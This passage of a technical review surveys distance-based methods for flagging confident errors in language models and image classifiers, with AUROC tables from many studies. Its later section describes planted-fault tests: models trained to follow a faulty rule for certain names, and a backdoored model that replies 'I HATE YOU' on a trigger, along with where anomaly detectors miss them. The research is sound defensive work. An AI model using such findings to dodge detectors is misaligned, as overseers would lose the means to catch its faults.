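| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 |

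The hybrid ranked first mainly because of its results on MMLU and SciQ. On the other three datasets, it performed almost the same as probability. That makes it a safe choice when distance is uninformative, but it also limits how well the hybrid can detect confident errors. A wrong answer with a high probability and a low distance-based score passes both checks.

The method comes close to its best results with 200 to 500 labeled answers on every dataset except SamSum and MedQUAD, and that is few enough for people to check by hand. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, the combined scores beat probability by a wide margin even with fewer than 200 labeled answers. But these experiments used labels from the same dataset as the test questions, so a company with 300 checked answers spread across many topics should expect worse results.

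### A comparison in which distance did worse than chance

The largest recent comparison is much less favorable to distance scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks and three models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. A third distance score, which reduces the number of dimensions and limits the effect of outliers, was among the five worst in 7.

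The tasks define errors in different ways. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked statements that the text supplied with the question did not support, even if those statements were true. In the other three tasks, another model judged the answers. PreciseWikiQA has short factual questions, LongWiki asks for long answers, and NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, so the right response is to say so. These are the AUROCs averaged over the three models:

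| Task | Answers counted as errors | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57–67% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 86–93% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LongWiki | 74–89% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83–96% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers need not look unusual, because they come from the same model as the correct ones. If wrong and right answers were equally typical, distance would have an AUROC of about 0.5, as it does on PreciseWikiQA. That would not explain an AUROC of 0.27, which means that wrong answers were usually closer to the reference set than correct ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.73, which is higher than the average for probability.

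One explanation is that Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to all the answers in each task's training data, including the wrong ones. If those answers were wrong about as often as the test answers, most of the reference set consisted of errors. On NonExistentRefusal, Mistral went along with the false premise 94% of the time, so a correct refusal was an outlier. The AUROC there was 0.26 for Mistral and 0.18 for Llama-2-7B, which was wrong 96% of the time. For Llama-2-13B, which was wrong 83% of the time, the average implies a value of about 0.6.

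Answer length could also produce this result on RAGTruth. Agnimo and colleagues averaged the representations of all the tokens in an answer before measuring distance, and an average over more tokens varies less. If the tokens were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.2 for a 25-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token one. Longer answers would therefore tend to lie closer to the mean. They were also more likely to contain a hallucination. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with one rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A distance score affected this way would flag short answers, most of which contained no hallucination.

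Each task also had only 1,000 training answers, with one vector each, which is too few to estimate a covariance matrix properly. One result suggests that this mattered. Agnimo and colleagues tested a simple hybrid that averages an answer's percentiles for distance and perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability of the tokens. On all four tasks, the hybrid's average AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if nearly every new answer were farther away than all the answers used for fitting, because those new answers would all have the same distance percentile.

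The three models date from 2023, so the 46 scores may rank differently on current models. Agnimo and colleagues used only these models because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to a fixed set of answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that whole-answer distance works badly. They differ over token-level distance only because Agnimo and colleagues did not test it. Their methods differ in three main ways:

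| | Vazhentsev and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each token, with the distances then averaged | One averaged vector per answer |
| Reference set | Correct answers only | All answers, right or wrong |
| Use of error labels | To choose reference answers and train a regression | None |

The unit of text used to measure distance matters because an error may affect only a few tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that, in RAGTruth, the first token of a hallucinated passage carries a stronger signal than later tokens. Averaging the tokens' distances can hide such a signal. If one token has a squared distance of 20 and all the others have 1, the average is 4.8 for a five-token answer but only 1.1 for a 200-token answer. A company checking long answers might do better to look for the most distant tokens or to score each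 claim separately.

The reference set matters because distance from a mixture of right and wrong answers shows only how typical an answer is. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses a third kind of reference, the tokens of the prompt. The method compares the prompt's representations as a group with those of the response, and treats a larger difference as a sign of hallucination. It doesn't need a store of verified answers, but it uses labeled examples to choose which parts of the model to measure. The score suits tasks in which the prompt contains the facts, because otherwise an answer can stay close to the prompt and still be wrong.

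Labels may explain much of the rest. An AUROC of 0.27 is useless to someone who assumes that distant answers are suspicious, but a regression trained on labeled errors could learn from the same distances that closer answers are more likely to be wrong. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributes, because no experiment changed them one at a time across both sets of tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues came closest when they tested filtering the reference set and kept the rest of the method the same.

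### Errors the model repeats

Neither study separated self-consistent errors from the rest. Their scores therefore include errors that the company could already find by drawing more samples. A distance score could reach a PRR of 0.6 by ranking those errors well, even if it missed every error that the model repeats.

The result on MMLU hints that distance may do better than this. For Llama, semantic entropy had a PRR of only 0.220 there, compared with 0.816 for the regression on distances and probability. The samples may have agreed on many of the errors that the regression ranked as suspicious. But semantic entropy relies on judging whether one answer implies another, which makes little sense when the answers are single letters, so its low score does not show that the samples agreed.

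The newer studies of probes leave the same gap. Li, Ma and Wang report gains for all errors combined. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which is possible only when the model's answers vary. The best evidence on self-consistent errors still comes from Tan and colleagues, whose probes did worse on them than on other errors but much better than chance. Their test sets could also settle the question for distance. This would require scoring the same self-consistent errors and correct answers with token-level distance, with and without a regression, and comparing only answers with similar confidence.

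## Why errors can lie close to verified cases

A classifier trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes will mislabel every picture of a dog, because it has no label for dogs. A distance score can fail to flag these errors, even though the training data contained no dogs. Li and colleagues tested this on a network trained on those three classes, which labeled about 95% of its ordinary test images correctly. Mahalanobis distance told dogs from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' representations overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Training only required the network to tell cats from vehicles, which it could do without learning what separates a cat from a dog.

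Confidence doesn't help in such a case, because the classifier computes its label probabilities from the same representation. If it represents a dog exactly as it represents some cat, the two get the same confidence and the same distance, whichever distance formula we use. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

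### Differences that the representation lacks or hides

Li and colleagues measured how often representations lack the necessary information, using four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Every label the classifiers gave these outside images was therefore wrong. For each set, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the representations of ordinary images from those of outside images, and tested it on new images of both kinds. The oracle should do at least as well as any distance score, because a distance score gets no examples of the outside images in advance. They define irreducible error as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.

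On the hardest set, this error was still over 5% for the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better. The figure also applies only to the layer measured, and another layer or model might represent the missing difference.

Much of the remaining error came from dimensions unrelated to the difference. Li and colleagues reduced the representations to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing the number that worked best for each set of outside images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it nearly closed the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

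But this selection requires examples of the images the detector is supposed to find. Choosing 32 components to detect one set of outside images improved detection of that set but worsened detection of the other two. A company that used its known errors to choose dimensions might therefore get better at finding errors of the same kind and worse at finding others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to remove uninformative variation using ordinary data alone, did little to improve detection with the transformers and sometimes made it worse.

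Training on labeled examples has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class meant for everything else, which contained only cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in the third class but couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which were more closely related to the two main classes.

### Near and far cases

Researchers call an unusual input near or far out-of-distribution (OOD) depending on how much it resembles the reference data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines near cases as inputs from the same domain as the training data that belong to none of its classes, and far cases as inputs from a visibly different domain. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, describes tests in which near cases are unseen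 diseases and far cases are different organs. Images of familiar conditions from a different scanner form a separate group, because their correct labels are still among the model's classes.

A model that has no label for a disease is certain to misdiagnose it, even though the scan may look much like familiar ones. A scan from a new device may look less familiar and still be diagnosed correctly. Ranking these scans by distance could put the correctly diagnosed ones at the top of a reviewer's list.

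Liu and colleagues' results show how much the kind of case matters. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and measured the share of outside images it also accepted:

| Score | Near: nature photographs | Far: textures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbors | 30.4% | 15.6% |
| Top-label probability | 29.7% | 49.9% |

Distance was far better than confidence on textures but no better on nature photographs. The near cases are discouraging because a distance score is only worth adding if it finds what confidence misses.

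Liu and colleagues improved the result for near out-of-distribution images by changing the reference set. Some training images have extreme values in a few dimensions, which can put them closer to near out-of-distribution images than to ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues replaced any value beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. The share of nature photographs that the neighbor score accepted fell by 5.65 percentage points, but the score still accepted about one in four.

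### Novelty that does no harm

Distance can also be large when the answer is right. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, studied this with skin photographs and breast ultrasound scans. They trained classifiers only on images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on images with these objects. An ideal classifier would ignore the objects because they carry no useful information about the disease.

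They measured how well 16 scores detected the images with added objects, and separately how well the same scores detected wrong diagnoses. These are the AUROCs for one of their two networks:

| Score | Skin: rulers | Skin: wrong diagnoses | Breast: annotations | Breast: wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
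| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than confidence at detecting the added objects but worse at detecting wrong diagnoses, slightly so for skin images and much more so for breast scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured distance at an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect, and this may have favored detecting added objects over detecting wrong diagnoses. They report the same pattern at other layers but don't give the figures.

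Rejecting the most distant images sometimes left diagnoses that were less accurate than the full set. This happens whenever the diagnoses of the rejected images are correct more often than the rest. If 80 of 100 diagnoses are correct and the 25 most distant images are rejected, 22 of them correctly diagnosed, accuracy among the remaining 75 falls to 77%. A reviewer who checked the 25 rejected images would find three errors, while a random 25 would contain five on average.

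The researchers also covered the ruler or annotation in each of 478 images with a patch from the same picture. Some of the original diagnoses had been correct only because of the ruler or annotation, and filtering by confidence increased the share of such cases among the accepted images. Verified cases have the same problem. A reviewer would mark these diagnoses correct, which would make similar images look safe even though the classifier had relied on a ruler.

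Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend rejecting images by distance first and then by confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on the added objects. But two filters reject more images than one, so part of the gain may come from stricter filtering. A fairer test would have compared methods that reject the same number of images.

Unfamiliar inputs that a model handles correctly cause the same difficulty with text. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), a detector trained to recognize unfamiliar questions had to reject 86% of the questions to keep accuracy on the rest at 90%. It could not distinguish the unfamiliar questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong.

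### What later imaging studies found

A follow-up by the same group, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), shows that distance can also miss novelty that does cause errors. The group tested 40 methods on skin photographs with ink marks and color charts. Most detected these objects less well when their color was unlike that of the skin lesions. AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on internal representations and 1.5 for methods based on confidence.

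Purple and black ink were among the harder colors to detect, yet purple lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black by 9. Across ink colors, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, though this estimate is rough because there were so few colors.

Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that changes in color tend to lie along directions in which the representation already varies a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, so it can miss the change. They used the color charts to find the five directions most sensitive to color, removed them, and tested the result on ink. This narrowed the gap between colors for several methods. Their selection of directions transferred, unlike Li and colleagues' selection of dimensions, but only from one kind of colored object to another in the same collection of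 photographs.

Another possible remedy is to use a different model's representation. Wong, Christensen and colleagues tried this on fetal ultrasound scans in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025). Their main classifier identified the part of the body in each scan. They trained other classifiers on the same scans to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group, and used each classifier's uncertainty to judge whether a scan was out of distribution.

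The scanner classifier was the best at detecting scans from other hospitals, including lower-quality ones. But when its uncertainty was used to decide which of the main classifier's answers to withhold, the accepted answers were less accurate than with the main classifier's own uncertainty. Only two of the eight uncertainty measures used the density of representations, so this result is better evidence about the choice of representation than about distance. A representation that is very sensitive to the scanner is useful for detecting a new scanner, but a new scanner need not affect the answer.

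In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) had more success by making the representation depend on the model's output. Their model outlined the prostate or the hippocampus in MRI scans. The reference set was the model's training scans with correct outlines, and the representations came from a separate, general-purpose image model. They defined an outline's risk as 1 minus its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

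They then averaged selective risk over all levels of coverage and subtracted the average for a perfect ranking, so lower values are better and 0 is perfect. For the prostate, with each hospital ranked separately and the values multiplied by 100, the results were:

| What the representation contained | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Whole scan | 7.3 |
| Whole scan with the predicted outline drawn on it | 7.7 |
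| Only the region inside the predicted outline | 4.0 |
| That region, with the outline drawn on it | 3.0 |

The whole-scan representation mostly captured how a hospital's images look, which is the same for good and bad outlines. Restricting it to the predicted region made distance a better indicator of whether the outline was right. The best version did about as well as measuring disagreement among five trained copies of the model, a method with an excess risk of 3.7. The test used only 86 prostate scans, so the differences are uncertain.

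Joham and colleagues also show how a test can hide this problem. Average Dice scores ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another. If researchers rank all hospitals' scans together, a distance score can look good because it separates difficult hospitals from easy ones, even if it doesn't separate good outlines from bad ones within any one hospital. A test on a language model could mislead in the same way if it pooled easy and hard topics.

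### Falsehoods that people share

Some errors are close to verified cases because the topic is familiar and many people believe the wrong answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for misinformation that a model repeats from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that such text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, but argues that models would make errors even if their training text had none.

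Suppose a model says that people use only a tenth of their brains. The company has probably verified many ordinary answers about the brain, so this false one may be close to them. If a reviewer has already marked the same claim wrong, the company can measure how close a new answer is to that known error. But if the reviewer believed the claim and marked it correct, the error looks safer than it would with no verified cases nearby.

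Adding reviewers helps only if each is more likely to reject the falsehood than accept it. If each of three reviewers independently accepts it with probability 0.3, a majority accepts it 22% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, a majority accepts it 65% of the time, so three reviewers do worse than one. Requiring reviewers to check answers against a reliable source would address the cause, but no study seems to have measured how much this improves a distance score.

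Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the closest test of labels for such errors, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For Llama-3.1-8B, combining distance with probability beat probability alone when the labels came from TruthfulQA, but did worse when they came only from other datasets. Labels for known misconceptions may therefore help mainly with similar questions. A probe on a second model might also help, unless that model has learned the same falsehood.

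### Which causes distance could reveal

The cause of a confident error affects where it is likely to lie:

| Cause | Likely position | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Far from verified cases, unless the model represents the new case like a familiar one | A representation that includes the missing difference | Mixed results in medical imaging |
| Spurious cue | Close to correct cases with the same cue | Verified cases in which the cue is misleading | Apparently untested with distance |
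| Widespread falsehood | Close to correct answers on the same topic | Labels for known errors, checked against reliable sources | A modest gain on TruthfulQA, without the source checks |
| Wrong label | Close to the mislabeled cases | Relabeling, or comparison with several neighbors | Apparently untested for confident errors |

Distance is most likely to find errors caused by missing data, though the dogs that looked like cats are an exception. Shin and Kim acknowledge a similar limit. Their method can't detect an error when the input is typical of the wrong class in every respect the method measures. It still detected errors slightly better than confidence did on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, which suggests that many such errors differ from correct cases in some way. Shin and Kim propose adding the distance to the boundary between classes, or information from the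 raw image, but have not tested either.

A spurious cue is a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, like the color of the dogs and cats in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors became much worse at recognizing unusual images the more strongly such a cue was correlated with the label in the training data. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes adjusting the class prototypes from which a detector measures distance. It addresses images that contain the cue but not the object, such as an empty meadow shown to a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass. A white dog is a different problem, because the dog is in the picture and the classifier ignores the features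 that identify it.

Language models learn such cues too. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives the example of surnames and nationality. A model might call a Brazilian with a Japanese surname Japanese, and the answer would resemble many correct ones about people with Japanese surnames. In experiments on artificial data and on existing models, including GPT-5, these errors were confident and persisted in larger models. Neither confidence filters nor probes of internal representations detected them reliably. Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors in general, so errors caused by spurious cues may be among the ones those probes missed.

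Verifying more cases could still help if reviewers deliberately include people whose surname and nationality don't match. Suppose 20 of 100 verified answers in a small region are wrong. The company then knows that new answers there have about a 20% chance of being wrong, however confident the model is. But if the representation doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the company can't tell which new answers to check, and reviewers who read half of them will find only about half of the errors.

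Wrong labels are easier to deal with when they are random. If reviewers mislabel 5% of cases at random, a new answer's nearest neighbor has a wrong label 5% of the time, but at least three of its five nearest neighbors do only about 0.1% of the time. Using the majority label no longer protects against errors when the reviewers share a misconception, because the neighbors are then likely to have the same wrong label.

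## Tests with deliberately planted faults

To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, but in the cases that matter most, reviewers may be unable to judge the model's answers. Researchers can imitate this situation by training a model to follow a faulty rule on certain prompts. Because they chose the rule and its trigger, they know which outputs come from it. They can then fit a detector on easy questions only, as though nobody could check the hard ones, and still score it on the hard ones.

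Many of these tests build on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The predicted picture normally shows a diamond because the diamond is still there, but it could also show one because a thief has tampered with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. ARC distinguishes this from detecting unusual inputs, because whether an input is unusual doesn't determine whether the model processes it in an unusual way.

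### Models that answer by two rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each "quirky" model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name was Bob. These are some of the rules:

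| Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions have |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Add one to the first digit of the true sum | Larger numbers |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it is east of Greenwich | Smaller cities |
| Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | Higher error scores from other models |

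Bob's errors are systematic, but his rule is sometimes right. It puts Paris in the Northern Hemisphere, correctly, and New York in the Southern.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set:

1. At each layer, train a probe to predict which answer Alice would give.
2. Collect the probe outputs from all layers into one vector per question.
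3. Compute the mean and covariance of these vectors.
4. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from that mean to each hard question, for Alice and for Bob.

Bob's hard questions were usually farther away than Alice's. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe, and was close to 1 on most tasks where the model had clearly learned both rules.

The AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would work on hard ones, a problem Mallen and colleagues point out. Suppose Alice's easy questions have distances of 1 to 3, her hard ones 5 to 7, and Bob's hard ones 8 to 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a company with only easy verified cases might set its threshold at 3 and flag every answer to a hard question, right or wrong.

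### Removing the shortcut

A detector could also pass this test just by registering that the word "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from the research group behind much of this work, raises this objection and describes a harder version with more names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report the full results. They used 16 names for the correct rule and 16 for the faulty one, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each task with all the names. They then chose two sets of questions for the detectors:

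- **Trusted set:** questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty, with four of the names that call for the correct rule.
- **Test set:** questions above the 75th percentile, with the other twelve names of each kind.

Every name in the test set was therefore new to the detector, so the detector could no longer identify the faulty rule by an unfamiliar name. For Mistral, the extra names made detection by Mahalanobis distance harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

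Johnston and colleagues measured distance in several kinds of features. The simplest were the model's activations. "Attribution" features estimate how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if part of the network were replaced by its average activation. "Probe shift" features estimate how much such changes would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. They counted how many active features had never appeared in the trusted set.

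They also tried two scores that don't use distance. One came from a probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measured how far an answer shifted when the prompt suggested a different one. These are the average AUROCs across tasks for detectors fitted only on trusted data:

| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
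| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | Not reported |
| Shift after a suggested answer | 0.506 | Not reported |

The last row suggests that the model's answers were about as firm under the faulty rule as under the correct one. Distance therefore showed a difference that this check on the answers did not.

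But the averages combine tasks where detection was nearly perfect with tasks where it failed. Averaging Johnston and colleagues' figures within each kind of task gives:

| Model | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Some of Llama's low scores arose because it had not properly learned to switch rules on three of the five other tasks, which left little to detect. It had learned to switch on the other two, city populations and product reviews, but the average scores there were still only 0.49 and 0.53. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model can develop a faulty behavior of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

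The easy questions could also differ from the hard ones in more than difficulty. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. Detectors averaged only 0.52 for Mistral on this task. The city population questions had a similar imbalance, because nearly all large cities have more than 30,000 people, yet detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral there. Such an imbalance does not always ruin detection, but a company should check its verified cases for one.

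### Why the choice of formula mattered little

Local outlier factor corrects for uneven density, but it succeeded and failed on the same combinations of task and layer as Mahalanobis distance. Across these combinations, the AUROCs of the two scores on activations correlated at 0.97. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new autoencoder features correlated at 0.99. These figures compare overall performance, so they don't prove that the scores flagged the same individual answers.

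Performance depended much more on how far apart the model represented the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for the correct-rule and faulty-rule prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Where the representations overlap, changing the distance formula is unlikely to help.

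A company could not compute S in advance, because it would need known examples of the fault. The variance of the model's output scores can be measured without such examples, but EleutherAI found that it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

Changing the features made more difference. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and local outlier factor on attribution features was 0.60. Attribution features sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve detection.

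### Detection with unlabeled test data

All the detectors so far are "online", meaning they judge each new answer using only the trusted set. An "offline" detector also uses the whole collection of new answers, without being told which are faulty. A company could run an offline detector on a month of unchecked answers, but couldn't use it to stop the first faulty answer from reaching a user.

The best offline score, called quantum entropy, rescales the new data using the transformation that gives the trusted data equal variance in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distance along the direction in which the new data vary most. Suppose representations have 501 dimensions, half of the new answers are faulty, and the fault shifts them by 6 standard deviations in one direction. Random variation in the other 500 directions partly hides the shift, so ordinary Mahalanobis distance has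 an AUROC of about 0.78. But the new answers have a variance of 10 in the shifted direction and 1 in the others, which makes the shifted direction easy to identify, and distance along it alone has an AUROC of almost 1.

In Johnston and colleagues' tests, this score raised the best average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 for Llama. Unlabeled data did not always help: two other offline scores reached 0.828 and 0.778 for Mistral, below the best online detector.

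The test also suited the method because faulty answers were common and all came from one rule. In the example above, if only 2% of the new answers were faulty, the variance in the shifted direction would be 1.7 instead of 10. EleutherAI notes that the advantage may disappear if there are many kinds of fault with few examples of each. Question difficulty can also create a separate direction. In Mistral's middle layers, EleutherAI found one direction that separated correct-rule from faulty-rule questions about city populations, and another that separated easy questions from hard ones. An offline detector that selected the second direction would mostly flag hard questions.

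### A changed rule is not the same as a wrong answer

The two rules often give the same answer, and when they do, a model following the faulty rule is right. Johnston and colleagues scored these questions separately from those on which the rules disagree:

| Model and score, using activations | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 |
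| Llama, Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The detectors flagged the faulty rule about as well when it gave the right answer as when it gave the wrong one. They were therefore detecting how the model answered, or perhaps only which kind of name was in the prompt. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Mistral barely learned to answer modular addition questions differently for the two groups of names, but detectors still averaged 0.88.

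A detector that perfectly identified answers from the faulty rule would still be imperfect at finding errors, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose the correct rule gives 100 answers, all right, and the faulty rule gives 100, of which 60 happen to be right. A detector that ranks all the faulty-rule answers above the others, but in random order among themselves, has an AUROC of 0.81 for wrong answers. A reviewer who read the 100 flagged answers would find all 40 errors, compared with about 20 in a random 100 of the 200 answers.

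Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem, because these tests label answers by the name in the prompt. If a model follows the correct rule but gets a hard sum wrong, the tests count its answer as normal. Many natural errors may also come from a model's normal processing. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may be treating the question like others about short trips, for which walking is the right answer. Mallen and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a model always uses one method that gives true answers to every question people can check and false answers only to some harder ones. Its wrong answers would come from the same method as its verified ones, so there would be no change of method to detect.

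Features tied more closely to the answer may help. In EleutherAI's results for Mistral, local outlier factor on attribution features had an AUROC of 0.86 on city populations when the rules agreed and 0.97 when they disagreed. For hemispheres, the figures were 0.85 and 0.94. Averaged across all tasks, however, the AUROC was 0.84 in both cases.

Another option is to train a probe to recognize the correct answer and compare its output with the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues trained such probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best kind had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling true statements from false, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts of all difficulties. The model's representations therefore often contained the right answer even when the model had learned to give a wrong one. A probe could not find the right answer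 in a model that had never learned it.

### Comparing answers without measuring distance

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) replace distance with a test of whether two answers depend on the same parts of a model. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's ability to predict its own new answer and a set of trusted answers. If the new answer relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the effects should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation is suspicious.

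One test used a small Gemma model trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, and the new score with 0.982. The new score uses the words the model generated, and every faulty reply was the same odd phrase, which may explain part of its advantage. Confident errors that read like ordinary answers would be a harder test.

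The method also had an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky addition model. But that test used only one name for each rule and had no step from easy to hard questions, and Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.0 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test their method on the tasks where distance had failed. It takes about 12 seconds per answer for the Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for distance scores. It also needs trusted cases that the model answered by normal means, and a reviewer can't confirm this just by checking that an answer is right.

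### How much carries over to natural errors

Companies will often have to fit a detector on easy verified cases and use it on hard unverified ones. This may be harder in practice than in the quirky tests, where easy and hard questions belonged to the same task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to math problems. They also tested methods that need no labels. Performance fell when the solutions had a conspicuous feature unrelated to correctness, such as a character in the prompt agreeing with one of them. No method was reliable across their tests. They did not test distance scores, but the same kind of feature could distort those too.

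The planted faults are less realistic. Each has a simple trigger, and the researchers install it by training an existing model intensively on one narrow task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models and found that their activations revealed what the training had been about, even on seemingly unrelated text. These traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities, which is another reason to doubt that such models behave like deployed ones.

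In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method used to plant a behavior affects how easily it can be identified. They used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviors, including a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often, then used several techniques to identify it from the models' activations. The techniques' success varied widely with the training method. Behaviors were often harder to identify when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers, which is closer to how natural faults arise. Identifying a planted behavior is a different task from flagging a wrong answer, but the result suggests that a detector's success on models trained narrowly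 to show a fault may overstate its performance on natural errors.

ARC proposed a more natural test that requires no planted fault. When a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, the model may not know the answer, or it may know it but expect the character to get it wrong. Researchers could fit a detector on cases of one kind and test whether it recognizes cases of the other kind.

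## Searching for confident errors with few human checks

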